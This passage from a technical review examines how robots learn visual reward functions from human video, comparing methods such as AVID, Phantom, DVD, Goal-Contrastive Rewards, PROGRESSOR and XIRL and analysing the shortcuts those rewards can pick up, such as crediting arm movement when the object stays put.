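where $x$ is a human image and $y$ a robot image. The first two terms reward translations that fool the discriminators. The last term requires that an image translated there and back return to its original form.

No term in this loss requires objects to stay in place. If $G$ moved every cup slightly to the left and $F$ moved it back, the last term would be zero, and the discriminators would have no basis for detecting the shift as long as real images also showed cups in those places.

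The robot images came from recordings of random movements. Between recordings, the researchers rearranged the scene by hand, for example opening the drawer or putting the cup in the gripper. Without such images, a discriminator could treat any held cup as a sign that the image was fake, and $G$ would learn to leave the cup out. For the human images, Smith and colleagues filmed 20 or 30 demonstrations per task and some aimless movement, which took about 20 minutes.

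### Turning the translated frames into a reward

A person picks the frames in which each stage of the task ends, such as the moment when the cup is in the coffee machine. CycleGAN translates these frames, and a classifier $C_s$ for each stage $s$ learns to separate them from other robot images. The reward for an image $o$ is

$$r = \log C_s(o).$$

The robot plans with a learned model of its own movements and chooses actions that should raise this reward. When the classifier's output passes 0.8, the robot asks a person to confirm success with a key press. If the person confirms, the image becomes an example of success. If not, it becomes an example of failure, and the robot moves randomly nearby to collect more labelled images. When the output stays below 0.8, the robot uses the previous stage's classifier to go back and try again.

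The key presses may matter as much as the translation. At the start, every example of success is a translated image with the arm in its final position, while the failures are real images of an arm moving at random. A classifier could separate them by the arm's position alone, or by flaws in the translation. A rejected attempt shows the arm near the right place with the task unfinished, the kind of example human video lacks. Smith and colleagues say that further training with the key presses reduces false positives and offsets the translation flaws. They used 131 key presses for one task and 126 for the other, but did not test a version without them.

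### Results on a coffee machine and a drawer

The coffee task has three stages: pick up a cup, place it in the machine and press the button. The other task has five stages, in which the robot opens a drawer, takes out a cup and puts it on top. The table gives the share of 10 trials in which the robot completed every stage without human help.

| Method | Coffee | Cup from drawer |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | 80% | 70% |
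| Imitation of whole translated videos | 0% | 0% |
| Time-contrastive reward from untranslated human video | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of real robot videos, with actions inferred | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of real robot videos, with recorded actions | 90% | 40% |

The time-contrastive reward is a goal-distance reward like HOLD-C's, and the robot learned from it with the same planner as AVID. The comparison favours AVID's reward, but AVID also used separate stages and key presses.

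Smith and colleagues show two translation errors, a misplaced gripper in a coffee image and a deformed cup in a drawer image. They blame such errors in part for the failure of imitation from whole translated videos. Imitation from real robot videos without recorded actions also scored 0% on both tasks, so the errors can't be the whole explanation. The evaluation may have hidden some of the errors' effect. Because it is hard to see whether the coffee machine's button has gone down, a coffee trial counted as a success if the gripper came within 5 centimetres above the button, where a programmed movement could then press it.

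In *Learning by Watching*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to make the reward less sensitive to translation errors. They translated a single human video with a similar method, MUNIT, and then reduced each frame to a few points that a second network had learned to track. The reward depends on the distance between the robot's current points and those in the translated video. The points leave out smeared textures and odd colours, but if the translation put the gripper in the wrong place, the points would be wrong too. Because they cover the arm's pose as well as the object's location, the robot can still earn reward for moving its arm without moving the object.

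Smith and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN for each task, each with its own robot images. This is hard to extend to thousands of hours of video from other people's kitchens.

### Phantom: drawing the robot from the hand's pose

*Phantom* replaces the learned translation with geometry. It produces training data for a policy, which predicts the robot's next movement, and not for a reward. The editing has four steps:

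1. A segmentation network finds the arm, and E2FGVI fills in the background.
2. A hand-pose network estimates 21 points on the hand. Its estimate of distance is poor, so the system shifts the whole hand to fit measurements from a depth camera.
3. The system converts the points into a gripper pose. With $x^{\text{th}}$ and $x^{\text{in}}$ for the tips of the thumb and index finger, the gripper's position and opening are

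$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^{\text{th}} + x^{\text{in}}\right), \qquad g = \lVert x^{\text{th}} - x^{\text{in}} \rVert.$$

4. A simulator renders the robot in that pose from the camera's viewpoint. The depth measurements determine which parts of the robot an object should hide.

To prevent slipping, the system treats the smallest 20% of openings in each demonstration as a fully closed gripper. When the real robot runs the policy, the system also draws the virtual robot over the real one, so that small differences in colour and texture don't matter.

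With 250 to 350 human demonstrations per task and no robot data, the robot placed a book in 92% of trials, stacked cups in 72% and tied a rope in 64%. With unedited video, it never succeeded at any task. Human appearance therefore stopped these policies from working at all, but it did not stop HOLD and VIP, whose goal images came from the robot's own camera.

### How good does the inpainting have to be?

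Phantom compares ways of treating the area behind the virtual robot, using a sweeping task in a lounge that was not in the training video. All the versions below draw the virtual robot in both training and testing.

| Area left by the human arm | Success |
|---|---|
| Filled by E2FGVI | 84% |
| Filled crudely, with visible artifacts | 76% |
| Black in training, with no black area in testing | 60% |
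| Black in training and in testing | 76% |

With 25 trials per version, good and crude inpainting differed by two trials, which could easily be chance. Good inpainting and a black area only in the training images differed by six. When a network added a similar black area to the robot's images too, the success rate returned to 76%. A mismatch between training and test images may therefore do more harm than crude images. The extra network made each run 73% longer on average.

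A method called Red Line also blacks out the arm in training and testing, but draws a red line along it instead of a virtual robot. It succeeded in 0% of trials on all five tasks, even though it was tested in the same scene as the human demonstrations. Phantom concludes that drawing the robot is essential.

That conclusion may not hold in every case. *MimicDroid* used the same black patch and red line with a real humanoid robot, which succeeded in 58% of trials with familiar objects in a familiar scene. A humanoid's arm looks and moves more like a person's than an industrial arm does, which may explain much of the difference. The policy also receives a few videos of the task before it acts.

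### Hiding random patches instead

MimicDroid's method needs no segmentation or rendering. It hides 1 to 16 patches at random in 80% of training images, so the policy can't depend on any one part of the picture. MimicDroid tested this in simulation by training the policy on a free-floating hand and then running it on a humanoid.

| Training | Success with the floating hand | Success with the humanoid |
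|---|---|---|
| Without random patches | 44% | 27% |
| With random patches | 46% | 43% |

These are averages over three levels of difficulty. Performance with the original hand barely changed, so the gain on the humanoid seems to come from better transfer between bodies. But the floating hand is simulated, so the test doesn't measure how well random patches would handle human skin and sleeves.

When training a reward, random patches would probably increase $\gamma$, because the network must estimate progress from the cup whenever a patch hides the hand. In other images, the patches would hide the cup and leave only the hand as a cue. The method therefore trains the reward to use both cues without favoring the object.

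### DexStitch: which fingers go behind the object

A robot hand drawn entirely in front of a cup seems to hover there without gripping it. A reward model trained on such images could learn to reward hovering as progress, which Verghese and Atkeson observed VIP doing. Correct occlusion therefore matters more for rewards than how realistic the metal looks.

Phantom needs a depth camera for this, while *DexStitch* works from ordinary colour video. A network estimates which fingers are touching the object. The system moves the robot's fingertips towards the same contact points, then builds the image in layers: the inpainted background, the fingers behind the object, the object itself, and the rest of the robot. It assumes the thumb is in front of the object and the other touching fingers are behind it. The researchers acknowledge that this holds when a hand wraps around an object but not for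 a pinch or a grasp from above.

They compared the resulting images with those from other methods only by eye and did not measure whether the correct layers improved the robot's success. With both the converted human video and 32 demonstrations that a person gave by steering the robot, their robot completed 77.5% of the skills in sequences of four household skills. It completed 35% without the video and 5% without the demonstrations. The converted video was useful, but far from equivalent to robot data. We can't tell from the experiment whether the images or the estimated actions were at fault.

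### Separating the effect of the images from the actions

*HuRo* (Jeong, Joo and colleagues, 2026) converted about 1,317 hours of human video with a similar pipeline. It trained one policy on the edited images and another on the original ones, with the same robot actions as targets for both. It then trained both policies on 16 to 43 real robot demonstrations per task.

In familiar conditions the edit made little difference, with average completion scores of 88.4% for edited video and 89.4% for original video. When the researchers moved objects or changed the look of the scene, edited video scored 72.2% and original video 55.7%. A policy trained on only a tenth of the edited video scored 59.5% in these conditions, slightly more than the policy trained on all of the original video. A few robot demonstrations can apparently hide the effect of the appearance gap until conditions change. A reward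 that seems to work well in the laboratory where its developers tuned it could have the same weakness.

Newer systems generate the robot instead of rendering it. *H2R-Grounder* erases the robot from real robot video, marks its pose and trains a model to draw it back in. It then erases the person from human video and adds the same kind of marks, so the model can draw a robot there. Since the model learns from real contact and occlusion, it may avoid the hovering hand. But it could also draw a secure grasp where the person fumbled. *H2R-Bench* (2026), a test for such systems, requires the generated video to preserve the task's goal, the necessary actions and the visible contact with objects.

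### H2R: an encoder that could supply a reward

*H2R* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training a reward with the newer editing pipeline. It drew robot arms over the hands in Ego4D and Something-Something v2 and trained image encoders on the edited footage. One encoder used R3M's training method, and Alakuijala and colleagues had already shown that R3M's embeddings can supply a goal-distance reward. However, *H2R* tested its encoders only as inputs to policies.

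On a real arm with a multi-fingered hand, replacing the human hand in the video with a robot image raised the R3M-style encoder's average success from 23.3% to 43.3% with one way of training the policy and from 15.0% to 38.3% with another. When the image showed a different arm from the one tested, success fell to 31.7% and 23.3%, still above the results with unedited video.

They also removed parts of the edit, using an encoder trained to fill in missing image patches. Each figure is an average over 60 trials.

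| Video used to train the encoder | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Original human video | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Hand erased, no robot drawn | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Hand erased, robot pasted at random | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Hand erased, robot aligned with the hand | 60.0% | 46.7% |

Erasing the hand alone did not help and may have hurt, whereas the Ag2Manip encoder, also trained on video without people, did well in imitation. The two encoders had different training objectives and inpainters. A policy also has to know where its gripper is, so it is at a disadvantage with an encoder that has never seen an end-effector, but a reward can do without that information once the object is moving. The table therefore can't show whether erasing or replacing the hand is better for a reward.

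Pasting the robot in at random is a poor way to train a policy, but it suggests a useful experiment for rewards. The arm no longer moves in step with the object, so the arm's position is a less reliable guide to progress. A more deliberate version could render a gripper that rises while the cup stays on the table, and label every frame as zero progress. In the cup example, training on such clips would penalise both $\alpha$ and the weight on a visible gripper. The rendering pipeline can already produce these clips because it controls the robot's pose separately from the background. Phantom, DexStitch and H2R make the robot follow the human hand, which preserves the link between arm and object that causes the false credit.

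## Adding robot video to the training data: DVD, Goal-Contrastive Rewards and PROGRESSOR

Drawing a robot over every hand takes several tools used in sequence, and each can introduce errors. It is simpler to leave the human video unedited and add some real robot video to the training set. This approach abandons HOLD's premise that varied human video is enough by itself, but a few dozen robot clips are fairly easy to record.

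Successful and failed robot clips correct different errors in the reward. In the cup example, a gripper that lifts the cup scores $1-\beta$ when it should score 1, so training on a successful lift lowers $\beta$, the weight on a visible human hand. It has no such effect on $\alpha$, the weight on end-effector motion, because the gripper and the cup rise together. Only failed clips, such as one of a gripper rising without the cup, penalise a reward that follows the arm.

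### DVD: judging whether two videos show the same task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network called DVD (Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator) to judge whether two videos show the same task. Its output $R$ lies between 0 and 1. Each training example has three videos. Two of them, $d_i$ and $d_i'$, show the same task, and $d_j$ shows a different one. Training minimises

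$$L = -\log R(d_i,d_i') - \log\left(1 - R(d_i,d_j)\right).$$

The loss is about 1.39 for a network that always outputs 0.5, and about 0.33 for one that outputs 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.2 for the other.

The human clips came from Something-Something v2, whose class labels identify clips of the same task. Each class had between 853 and 3,170 clips, while the robot had only 120 for each of three tasks, so Chen and colleagues drew robot clips about half of the time. When every task has clips of both kinds, the two bodies match in about half of the same-task pairs and half of the different-task pairs, so the type of body doesn't help the network tell whether two clips show the same task. The network has to use something that a hand and a gripper closing a drawer have in common, which could be the drawer or the direction in which the end-effector moves.

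DVD encodes each video with a frozen network pretrained on all of Something-Something v2, so the robot clips train only the layers that compare two encodings. Those layers can learn to ignore features that differ between human and robot bodies, but they can't use anything about the robot that the encoder doesn't capture.

### From a similarity score to a plan

A person specifies a task by supplying one human video of it. A separate network predicts the video that would result from a sequence of robot actions. In simulation, the planner draws 100 random sequences of 20 actions, predicts a video for each, and uses DVD to score each prediction against the human video. The robot carries out one of the five highest-scoring sequences, chosen at random, and repeats the process twice more.

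No policy is trained to maximise the reward here, but a shortcut in the reward could still mislead the planner. It may choose an action sequence in which the arm moves in the right direction but misses the drawer, if the predicted video still scores well.

The reward was learned without data from the test environments, but the prediction network learned from 10,000 episodes of random movement in each one.

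### Tests in new environments and on new tasks

In the first test, the simulated robot had to close a drawer, turn a tap and push a cup towards a coffee machine. Chen and colleagues trained DVD on these tasks in one environment, then changed the colours, the camera angle and the arrangement of objects. Adding human video raised average success by about 20 percentage points over robot video alone. Cutting the robot clips from 120 to 20 per task lowered success only slightly.

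In the second test, the training data included no video of the three target tasks. The robot clips instead showed a drawer opening, an object moving from right to left, and an arm that moved no objects. The table gives success rates in the original environment, averaged over three sets of 100 trials.

| Training video | Close drawer | Turn tap | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random policy) | 20.0% | 9.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
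| Robot only | 67.3% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 32.7% |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66.3% | 19.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59.0% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 57.7% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 31.7% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 46.0% |

With robot video alone, the robot often closed the drawer, but it almost never turned the tap, and it pushed the cup no more often than the random policy did. Chen and colleagues suspect that it moved to the same area whatever the task. If so, the reward had learned a shortcut from the robot clips, based on where the arm goes in one particular scene. Human clips come from many viewpoints, which makes that location a poor cue, so adding them seems to have corrected the fault in this experiment.

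The average hides a trade-off, since success at closing the drawer fell by more than half between no human tasks and twelve.

Chen and colleagues also trained DVD with 80 clips for each of two tasks from a real WidowX200 arm working at a filing cabinet, then moved the robot to a toy kitchen. With robot video alone, the robot closed the kitchen door in 5 of 20 trials, the same as a random policy. With human video of six tasks added, it succeeded in 13. On an unseen task, pushing a tissue box to the left, successes rose from 6 to 14. But six tasks was the best of four settings, and the average across all four was about 10 successes in 20 trials on each task.

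### Does DVD follow the drawer or the arm?

Chen and colleagues trained DVD on human video and a small amount of robot video. Their closest comparison is with Concept2Robot, an earlier reward that uses a classifier trained on Something-Something v2 without robot clips. DVD's average success across the simulated environments was more than 20 points higher than Concept2Robot's. At the toy kitchen door, Concept2Robot succeeded in 4 of 20 trials. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a little robot video is important. However, Concept2Robot also differs from DVD in scoring a video by its category instead of comparing it with a demonstration, so the robot clips may not account for the whole difference.

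Some of DVD's training clips could lower $\alpha$. One human class shows people poking things so lightly that they don't move, and in some robot clips nothing moves either. But a poke looks different from a push, so the network could tell them apart by the hand's motion. A stricter example would show the arm making the full closing movement while the drawer stays open, and would be labeled as a different task from closing it. Chen and colleagues show a predicted video in which the real kitchen door stays open, and DVD gives it a low score. They don't report how often DVD ranks such failures above successes. DVD's results are good evidence that training on robot clips makes the network familiar with the robot, but they don't establish whether the reward depends on what happens to the object.

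### Goal-Contrastive Rewards: learning from the robot's failures

In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) give an example of a reward that tracks the arm's pose rather than whether the task succeeded. A network trained with VIP's loss gave a high value to an image in which the arm had reached its final pose without picking up the cube. They note that robots in training tend to find such errors because the false goal is easier to reach than the real one.

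Their method, GCR, keeps VIP's loss and adds two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{VIP}} - \omega_1 S(g,g') + \omega_2 S(g,g_{\text{neg}}).$$

$S$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, from −1 to 1, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are weights. The images $g$ and $g'$ show the goal in successful episodes, while $g_{\text{neg}}$ comes from the end of one of the robot's recent failed attempts. Training moves the embeddings of successful endings closer together and those of failed endings away from them. The failed endings serve the same purpose as the empty-gripper clip, and the robot supplies new ones whenever it finds another way to earn reward without completing the task.

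GCR rescales the similarity to $\Phi = (S+1)/2$ and rewards each step with the change in $\Phi$, plus a sparse reward for success. Suppose the starting image has a similarity of 0 to the goal, so $\Phi = 0.5$. If the arm reaches its final pose without the cube, and that image has a similarity of 0.8, then $\Phi = 0.9$ and the rewards for the failed attempt add up to 0.4. If training lowers that similarity to −0.2, they add up to −0.1.

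This requires a way to tell which attempts failed. In simulation, the program has this information. On real robots, Biza and colleagues used an object detector and a segmentation network, or asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about the image. If one of these checks labels a failed attempt as a success, GCR won't use that attempt as a negative example.

In simulation, GCR learned to lift a cube in two environments and to move a can, succeeding in all four runs of each task. It learned to stack cubes in one run of four. With VIP's loss alone, the robot learned only one of the two cube-lifting tasks, even when VIP kept training on the robot's own practice images. VIP then had footage of the robot's attempts, but its loss had no term that treated failed endings as failures. The demonstrations in these tests showed robots, so the comparison concerns a shortcut based on the robot's arm, not one based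 on human hands.

### Human drawer videos for a Spot robot

To test transfer from people, Biza and colleagues filmed 100 videos of three participants opening a drawer and added them to demonstrations by Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. They repeated the Spot videos during training so that the human and robot videos had equal weight, and took goal images only from Spot. The human videos helped Spot learn the task, and the benefit was larger than in two simulated tasks where the extra videos came from a different robot arm. They present all three results as learning curves.

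In a test on one of the three tasks, setting $\omega_1$ to zero removed the term that pulls goal images together, and the benefit of the extra videos disappeared. Mixing footage of two bodies may therefore help only if the loss also links their finished states. XIRL applies this idea to every stage of a task.

The human and robot embeddings overlapped most while the drawer was being pulled open. This could be because the reward follows the drawer, but the hand and the gripper also move in the same direction at that point. It is more informative that Spot learned four ways to open the drawer in separate runs. It gripped the handle, the top or the bottom, or hooked a finger through the handle from above. A reward tied to one arm pose would have discouraged some of these. The sparse reward for success may also have helped, so this evidence is only suggestive.

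GCR targets the shortcut more directly than DVD because when a robot misses the handle, the image of that miss becomes training data for correcting the reward. However, Biza and colleagues did not measure how much reward a missed handle earned after training, and they did not train GCR on human video without robot demonstrations.

### PROGRESSOR: lowering the estimate on the robot's own frames

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, use a progress reward that takes three images: a starting frame $i$, the current frame $j$ and a goal frame $g$. In an expert video, the label is

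$$\frac{j-i}{g-i}.$$

The network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread, and the reward is lower when the spread is wide. While the robot practises, a step called push-back trains the network on the robot's own frames with a target of $0.9\mu$, where $\mu$ is the network's current estimate. Training on the expert videos continues during this time.

Push-back needs no success detector, because it lowers the estimate for every practice frame. An estimate of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and after ten full rounds it would be about 0.28. A frame unlike anything in the expert videos can keep falling towards zero. If the frame looks the same as an expert frame with label $p$, the two targets compete. With equal weights and squared errors, the estimate settles where

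$$(\mu - p) + 0.1\mu = 0,$$

or at about $0.91p$. Push-back should therefore remove most of the credit for a missed grasp and little of the credit for expert behaviour.

This works only if the expert and the robot look alike. If the expert videos show a human hand and the practice frames show a gripper, push-back lowers the estimate for every gripper frame, including those of real lifts. In the cup example with $\beta = 1$, the network could satisfy both objectives perfectly by scoring the height of a human hand and giving zero to any image without one, so push-back would strengthen the hand shortcut.

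Ayalew and colleagues did not face this problem, because they used push-back only in the Meta-World simulator, with 100 expert videos of the same robot for each of six tasks. Push-back helped most with opening a door and using a hammer. On a simple reaching task, the robot's return fell as training went on. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising the robot even when it behaved much like the expert.

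On a real UR5 arm, PROGRESSOR tested another reward trained only on human video, using about 1.3 million frames of Epic-Kitchens and no push-back. The policies learned by reward-weighted imitation from 20 successful and 20 failed robot demonstrations for each of four tasks. In the failed drawer-opening demonstrations, for example, the arm missed the handle by a few centimetres. On average, PROGRESSOR's reward led to more successes than R3M or VIP trained on the same human video.

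The size of this gain is hard to explain because the paper's formula weights each action by $e^{0.1r}$. An action with a reward of 1 therefore counts only about 11% more than one with a reward of 0, unless the researchers rescaled the rewards first.

Ayalew and colleagues also plot estimated progress for successful and failed attempts to push a block, and PROGRESSOR separates the two more clearly than R3M or VIP. But in the failed pushes, the arm and the block both stop halfway, so a reward that tracked only the arm would also separate failures from successes. The missed drawer handle would be a better test.

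### General reward models of 2026

Newer reward models are meant to work for many robots and tasks. They start from a vision-language model and score a video against a written instruction.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on about 45,000 examples. All of their reward data came from robots, so there was no human video to remove in an ablation. They report errors by source dataset, which is close to a breakdown by robot. The larger model had an average error of 0.665 on a progress scale from 1 to 5, but its error was 1.394 on a dataset from a two-armed xArm robot.

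In Lee and colleagues' ablations, removing artificial negative examples raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450. They make these examples by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, or by cutting the video short. The arm and the object both stop early in a shortened clip, so these clips do little to lower $\alpha$.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) mixes human and robot video. Its training set has 1.06 million clips, including 37,030 from Epic-Kitchens and 35,902 from collections that contain both human and robot recordings. Human video therefore makes up less than 7% of the total. Robometer learns to estimate progress and to choose which of two videos better completes an instruction. Failed clips need no progress labels for the second task, because they only have to be ranked below successful ones.

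The next table shows how the comparisons and failed clips affected results on videos from new scenes. Kendall's coefficient measures how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Correlation with time on successes | Kendall's coefficient | Success reward minus failure reward |
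|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed clips | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed clips | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, the rise from 0.31 to 0.64 means the share of correctly ordered pairs grew from about 66% to 82%. Correlation with time hardly changed, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement. Training on failures still did not make the reward safe from exploitation. In the CriticHack experiment, which used Robometer, policies learned to open the wrong drawer.

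Liang and colleagues do not remove the human video in their main ablations, but an indirect comparison suggests that it contributed little to ranking. Robometer had a Kendall's coefficient of 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's robot data alone, about the same as the 0.54 it reached on the much larger mixture without failed clips. However, RoboReward's data include failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human video.

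The paper's most direct evidence comes from early experiments in which training only on Epic-Kitchens helped to predict rewards for robot video, while training on EgoDex, another collection of first-person human video, did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that the varied, cluttered kitchens explain the difference, but give no figures.

Robometer's main scores also combine results from different robots, though an appendix breaks them down by dataset. According to the text, the test set of new scenes includes human hands, but the detailed list contains only robots. Neither paper's main results compare scores for hands and grippers performing the same tasks, which would show how much of the appearance gap remains.

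## Aligning progress across different bodies: XIRL

Goal-Contrastive Rewards links different bodies only at the end of a task, by pulling together the embeddings of their finished states. Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or XIRL (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), links bodies at every stage, because different bodies often need different strategies. To put five pens in a cup, a person may scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. The two videos differ in length and in most of their movements, but both start with pens on the table and end with pens in the cup. XIRL trains its encoder by searching for such shared stages.

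### A round trip between two videos

Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, designed the loss that XIRL uses. They wanted to match the stages of an action across videos without labelling any frames. For a frame in one video, the method finds the most similar frame in a second video, then finds the frame in the first video that is most similar to that one. The original frame is cycle-consistent if the second search returns to it.

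A network can't learn from this check directly, because a small change in the embeddings usually leaves the nearest frame the same. The method therefore replaces the nearest frame with a weighted average. Let $U_0, U_1, \dots$ be the embeddings of the first video and $V_0, V_1, \dots$ those of the second. For frame $t$ of the first video, the soft nearest neighbour in the second is

$$\tilde{V} = \sum_j a_j V_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{-\lVert U_t - V_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert U_t - V_m\rVert^2}}.$$

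The way back gives each frame $k$ of the first video a weight

$$b_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde{V} - U_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert \tilde{V} - U_m\rVert^2}}.$$

These weights add up to 1, so they define an expected frame index $\mu$. The loss is the squared difference between this index and the starting one:

$$\mu = \sum_k b_k\,k, \qquad L = (\mu - t)^2.$$

Suppose each embedding is a single number. The first video has embeddings (0, 2, 4) and the second has (0, 0, 4), with frames numbered from 0. Frame 1 of the first video has embedding 2, which is a squared distance of 4 from every frame of the second, so all three weights are 1/3 and the soft nearest neighbour is 4/3. Its squared distances to the frames of the first video are about 1.78, 0.44 and 7.11, which gives return weights of 0.208, 0.791 and 0.001. The expected index is about 0.793 and the loss is about 0.043.

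The trip does not return exactly to frame 1 because the second video has no halfway stage. It stays at the start and then reaches the end in one step, like a video of a hand moving all the pens together. If the second video were also (0, 2, 4), the trip from frame 1 would return to exactly 1 and the loss would be zero.

XIRL samples 40 frames from each video in its main experiments and rescales the frame numbers, so the videos can have different lengths. It also sharpens the weights with a temperature setting, which the example leaves out. Dwibedi and colleagues' version divides the squared error by the variance of the return weights and adds a penalty for a wide spread, but XIRL does neither. Without these terms, an encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would have no loss on the middle frame, because the average of all the frame numbers equals that frame's number, though it would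 still have a loss on the other frames.

### What the loss requires of two bodies

A three-frame version of the cup example shows which shortcuts this loss can remove. A person lifts a cup, and the hand and cup are both at heights 0, 2 and 4 in the three frames. One encoder records the height of the cup, another the height of any end-effector, and a third the height of a visibly human hand. The table gives the average loss for round trips that start in this clip and pass through a second clip.

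| Height recorded by the encoder | Second clip: another person lifts the cup | Second clip: gripper lifts the cup | Second clip: gripper rises without the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| Any end-effector | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Visibly human hand | 0.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

With human clips alone, the loss can't distinguish the three encoders. Adding a clip of a gripper lifting the cup raises the loss for the human-hand encoder, which detects no progress in that clip. As with the successful robot clips in DVD, this should lower $\beta$, the weight on the human hand, but not $\alpha$, the weight on motion.

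The last column shows why XIRL needs successful demonstrations. The loss treats every video as showing the same task from start to finish, so the failed clip produces a higher loss for the encoder that correctly registers no progress than for the one that follows the arm.

XIRL can still lower $\alpha$ if the bodies move differently enough. A gripper that fetches pens one at a time keeps returning to the table, so its position matches that of a scooping hand only at some stages. The number of pens in the cup is then a better guide than position for the round trip, an advantage it lacks when the two bodies follow the same path.

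The loss also doesn't require two bodies to have the same embedding at the same stage. Suppose the encoder adds a second number to each embedding, 0 for a hand and $c$ for a gripper. Every squared distance between embeddings from the two videos grows by $c^2$, so every exponential in the formulas is multiplied by $e^{-c^2}$. This factor cancels, so the loss is the same for any $c$. An encoder can therefore still record which body is in the picture, as long as its embeddings change in the same way for both bodies as the task advances.

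### Distance to an averaged goal

After training the encoder $\phi$, XIRL averages the embeddings of the last frame of every demonstration to get a goal $g$. The reward for an image $s$ is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance from a demonstration's first frame to the goal. In the numerical example, both videos end at 4, so $g = 4$. Setting $\kappa$ to 16, the squared distance from the first frame, gives rewards of −1 at the start, −0.25 halfway and 0 at the end.

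Because XIRL's reward squares the distance, an arm that covers half of the embedded distance without the object earns 75% of the possible improvement, compared with 12% under Ag2Manip's exponential reward. If the encoder follows the arm at all, this larger partial credit gives the robot more incentive to move its arm without the object.

Unlike HOLD and VIP, XIRL takes its goal from videos of other bodies, so it doesn't need a photograph of the robot with the task complete. A constant difference in appearance does little harm. With equal numbers of hand and gripper videos, the offset $c$ would lower the gripper's reward by $c^2/(4\kappa)$ at every step, which leaves the ranking of its behaviours unchanged in episodes of fixed length. An unfamiliar arm is a greater risk if its effect on the embedding changes with its pose, because a useless pose could then look like progress.

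### Sweeping debris with sticks and a gripper

To test the reward on bodies missing from the training data, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes three blocks of debris into a pink zone. The agent is a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep all the debris at once and takes 48 steps on average. The short stick and the gripper often move one block at a time and take about 82 and 111 steps, respectively.

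The researchers trained an expert policy for each agent on the true reward and kept 1,000 successful demonstrations per agent. In each of four experiments, they held out one agent, trained the encoder on the other three, and used the resulting reward to train the held-out agent by reinforcement learning. The encoder scored images, but the policy received the exact positions of the agent and the blocks, so an unfamiliar appearance could affect only the reward.

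They compared XIRL with four other ways of producing a reward:

- TCN applies a time-contrastive loss within single videos and never compares one body directly with another.
- LIFS does match frames across bodies, but assumes that all of them work at the same rate.
- A goal classifier learns to separate the last frames of the demonstrations from earlier ones.
- ImageNet features come from a network trained on ordinary photographs, with no further training on the demonstrations.

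Across five random seeds, Zakka and colleagues found that XIRL transferred to the held-out agents much better than the other learned rewards. Agents also learned at least as efficiently with XIRL as with the true reward, which rises only when a block enters the zone. XIRL's reward can rise earlier, for example as an agent moves towards a block.

The result is good evidence that aligning stages helps when bodies use different strategies. LIFS is the most informative comparison because it also links frames across bodies, but pairs them by time step. After 24 steps, the long stick is halfway through an average run and the gripper is only about a fifth of the way through its own, so pairing by time step can match different stages of the task.

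However, the appearance gap in this test is small, because the agents differ in shape but move through the same simple scene under the same overhead camera. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) reports that XIRL's estimate of progress gets much worse when the demonstrations don't look like the scene where the robot learns. The held-out agents also vary in difficulty. The medium stick is between two sticks the encoder has seen in length, while the gripper's shape and movement are unlike those of any other agent.

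### Learning from only one other body

Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques repeated the sweeping task in *Learn what matters* (2022), using demonstrations from a single other agent. The gripper learned from the long stick, and vice versa. In both cases, their method, UDIL, consistently outperformed XIRL and came close to the maximum score.

The test ran both methods on lists of positions, so it doesn't show how either handles differences in appearance. Its version of XIRL rewarded an agent for approaching the average final state of the demonstrations, which included the demonstrating agent's position. UDIL first removes the parts of the state that seem irrelevant to the task. To find these parts, it mixes real transitions from the demonstrations with false ones, made by pairing two states at random, and measures how well each number in the state distinguishes the two kinds. The block positions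 scored high and the agent's position scored low.

This supports the idea that matching another body's position is a poor goal when the two bodies work differently, but it doesn't show whether XIRL's image encoder would make the same mistake after training on one body.

### From human video to a simulated Sawyer arm

Zakka and colleagues then moved from two-dimensional agents to real human video. They took the videos and a simulated pushing task from *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) and used its method, RLV, as a baseline.

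RLV adds human videos to the experience from which a robot learns. A network estimates the robot action that would produce each change in the video. RLV gives the last step of a human video a large reward and every other step a small one. The robot's own attempts receive the simulator's true reward. To help the action estimates transfer, a discriminator is trained to distinguish human embeddings from robot embeddings, and the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. This penalises the body offset $c$, which temporal cycle-consistency does not penalise.

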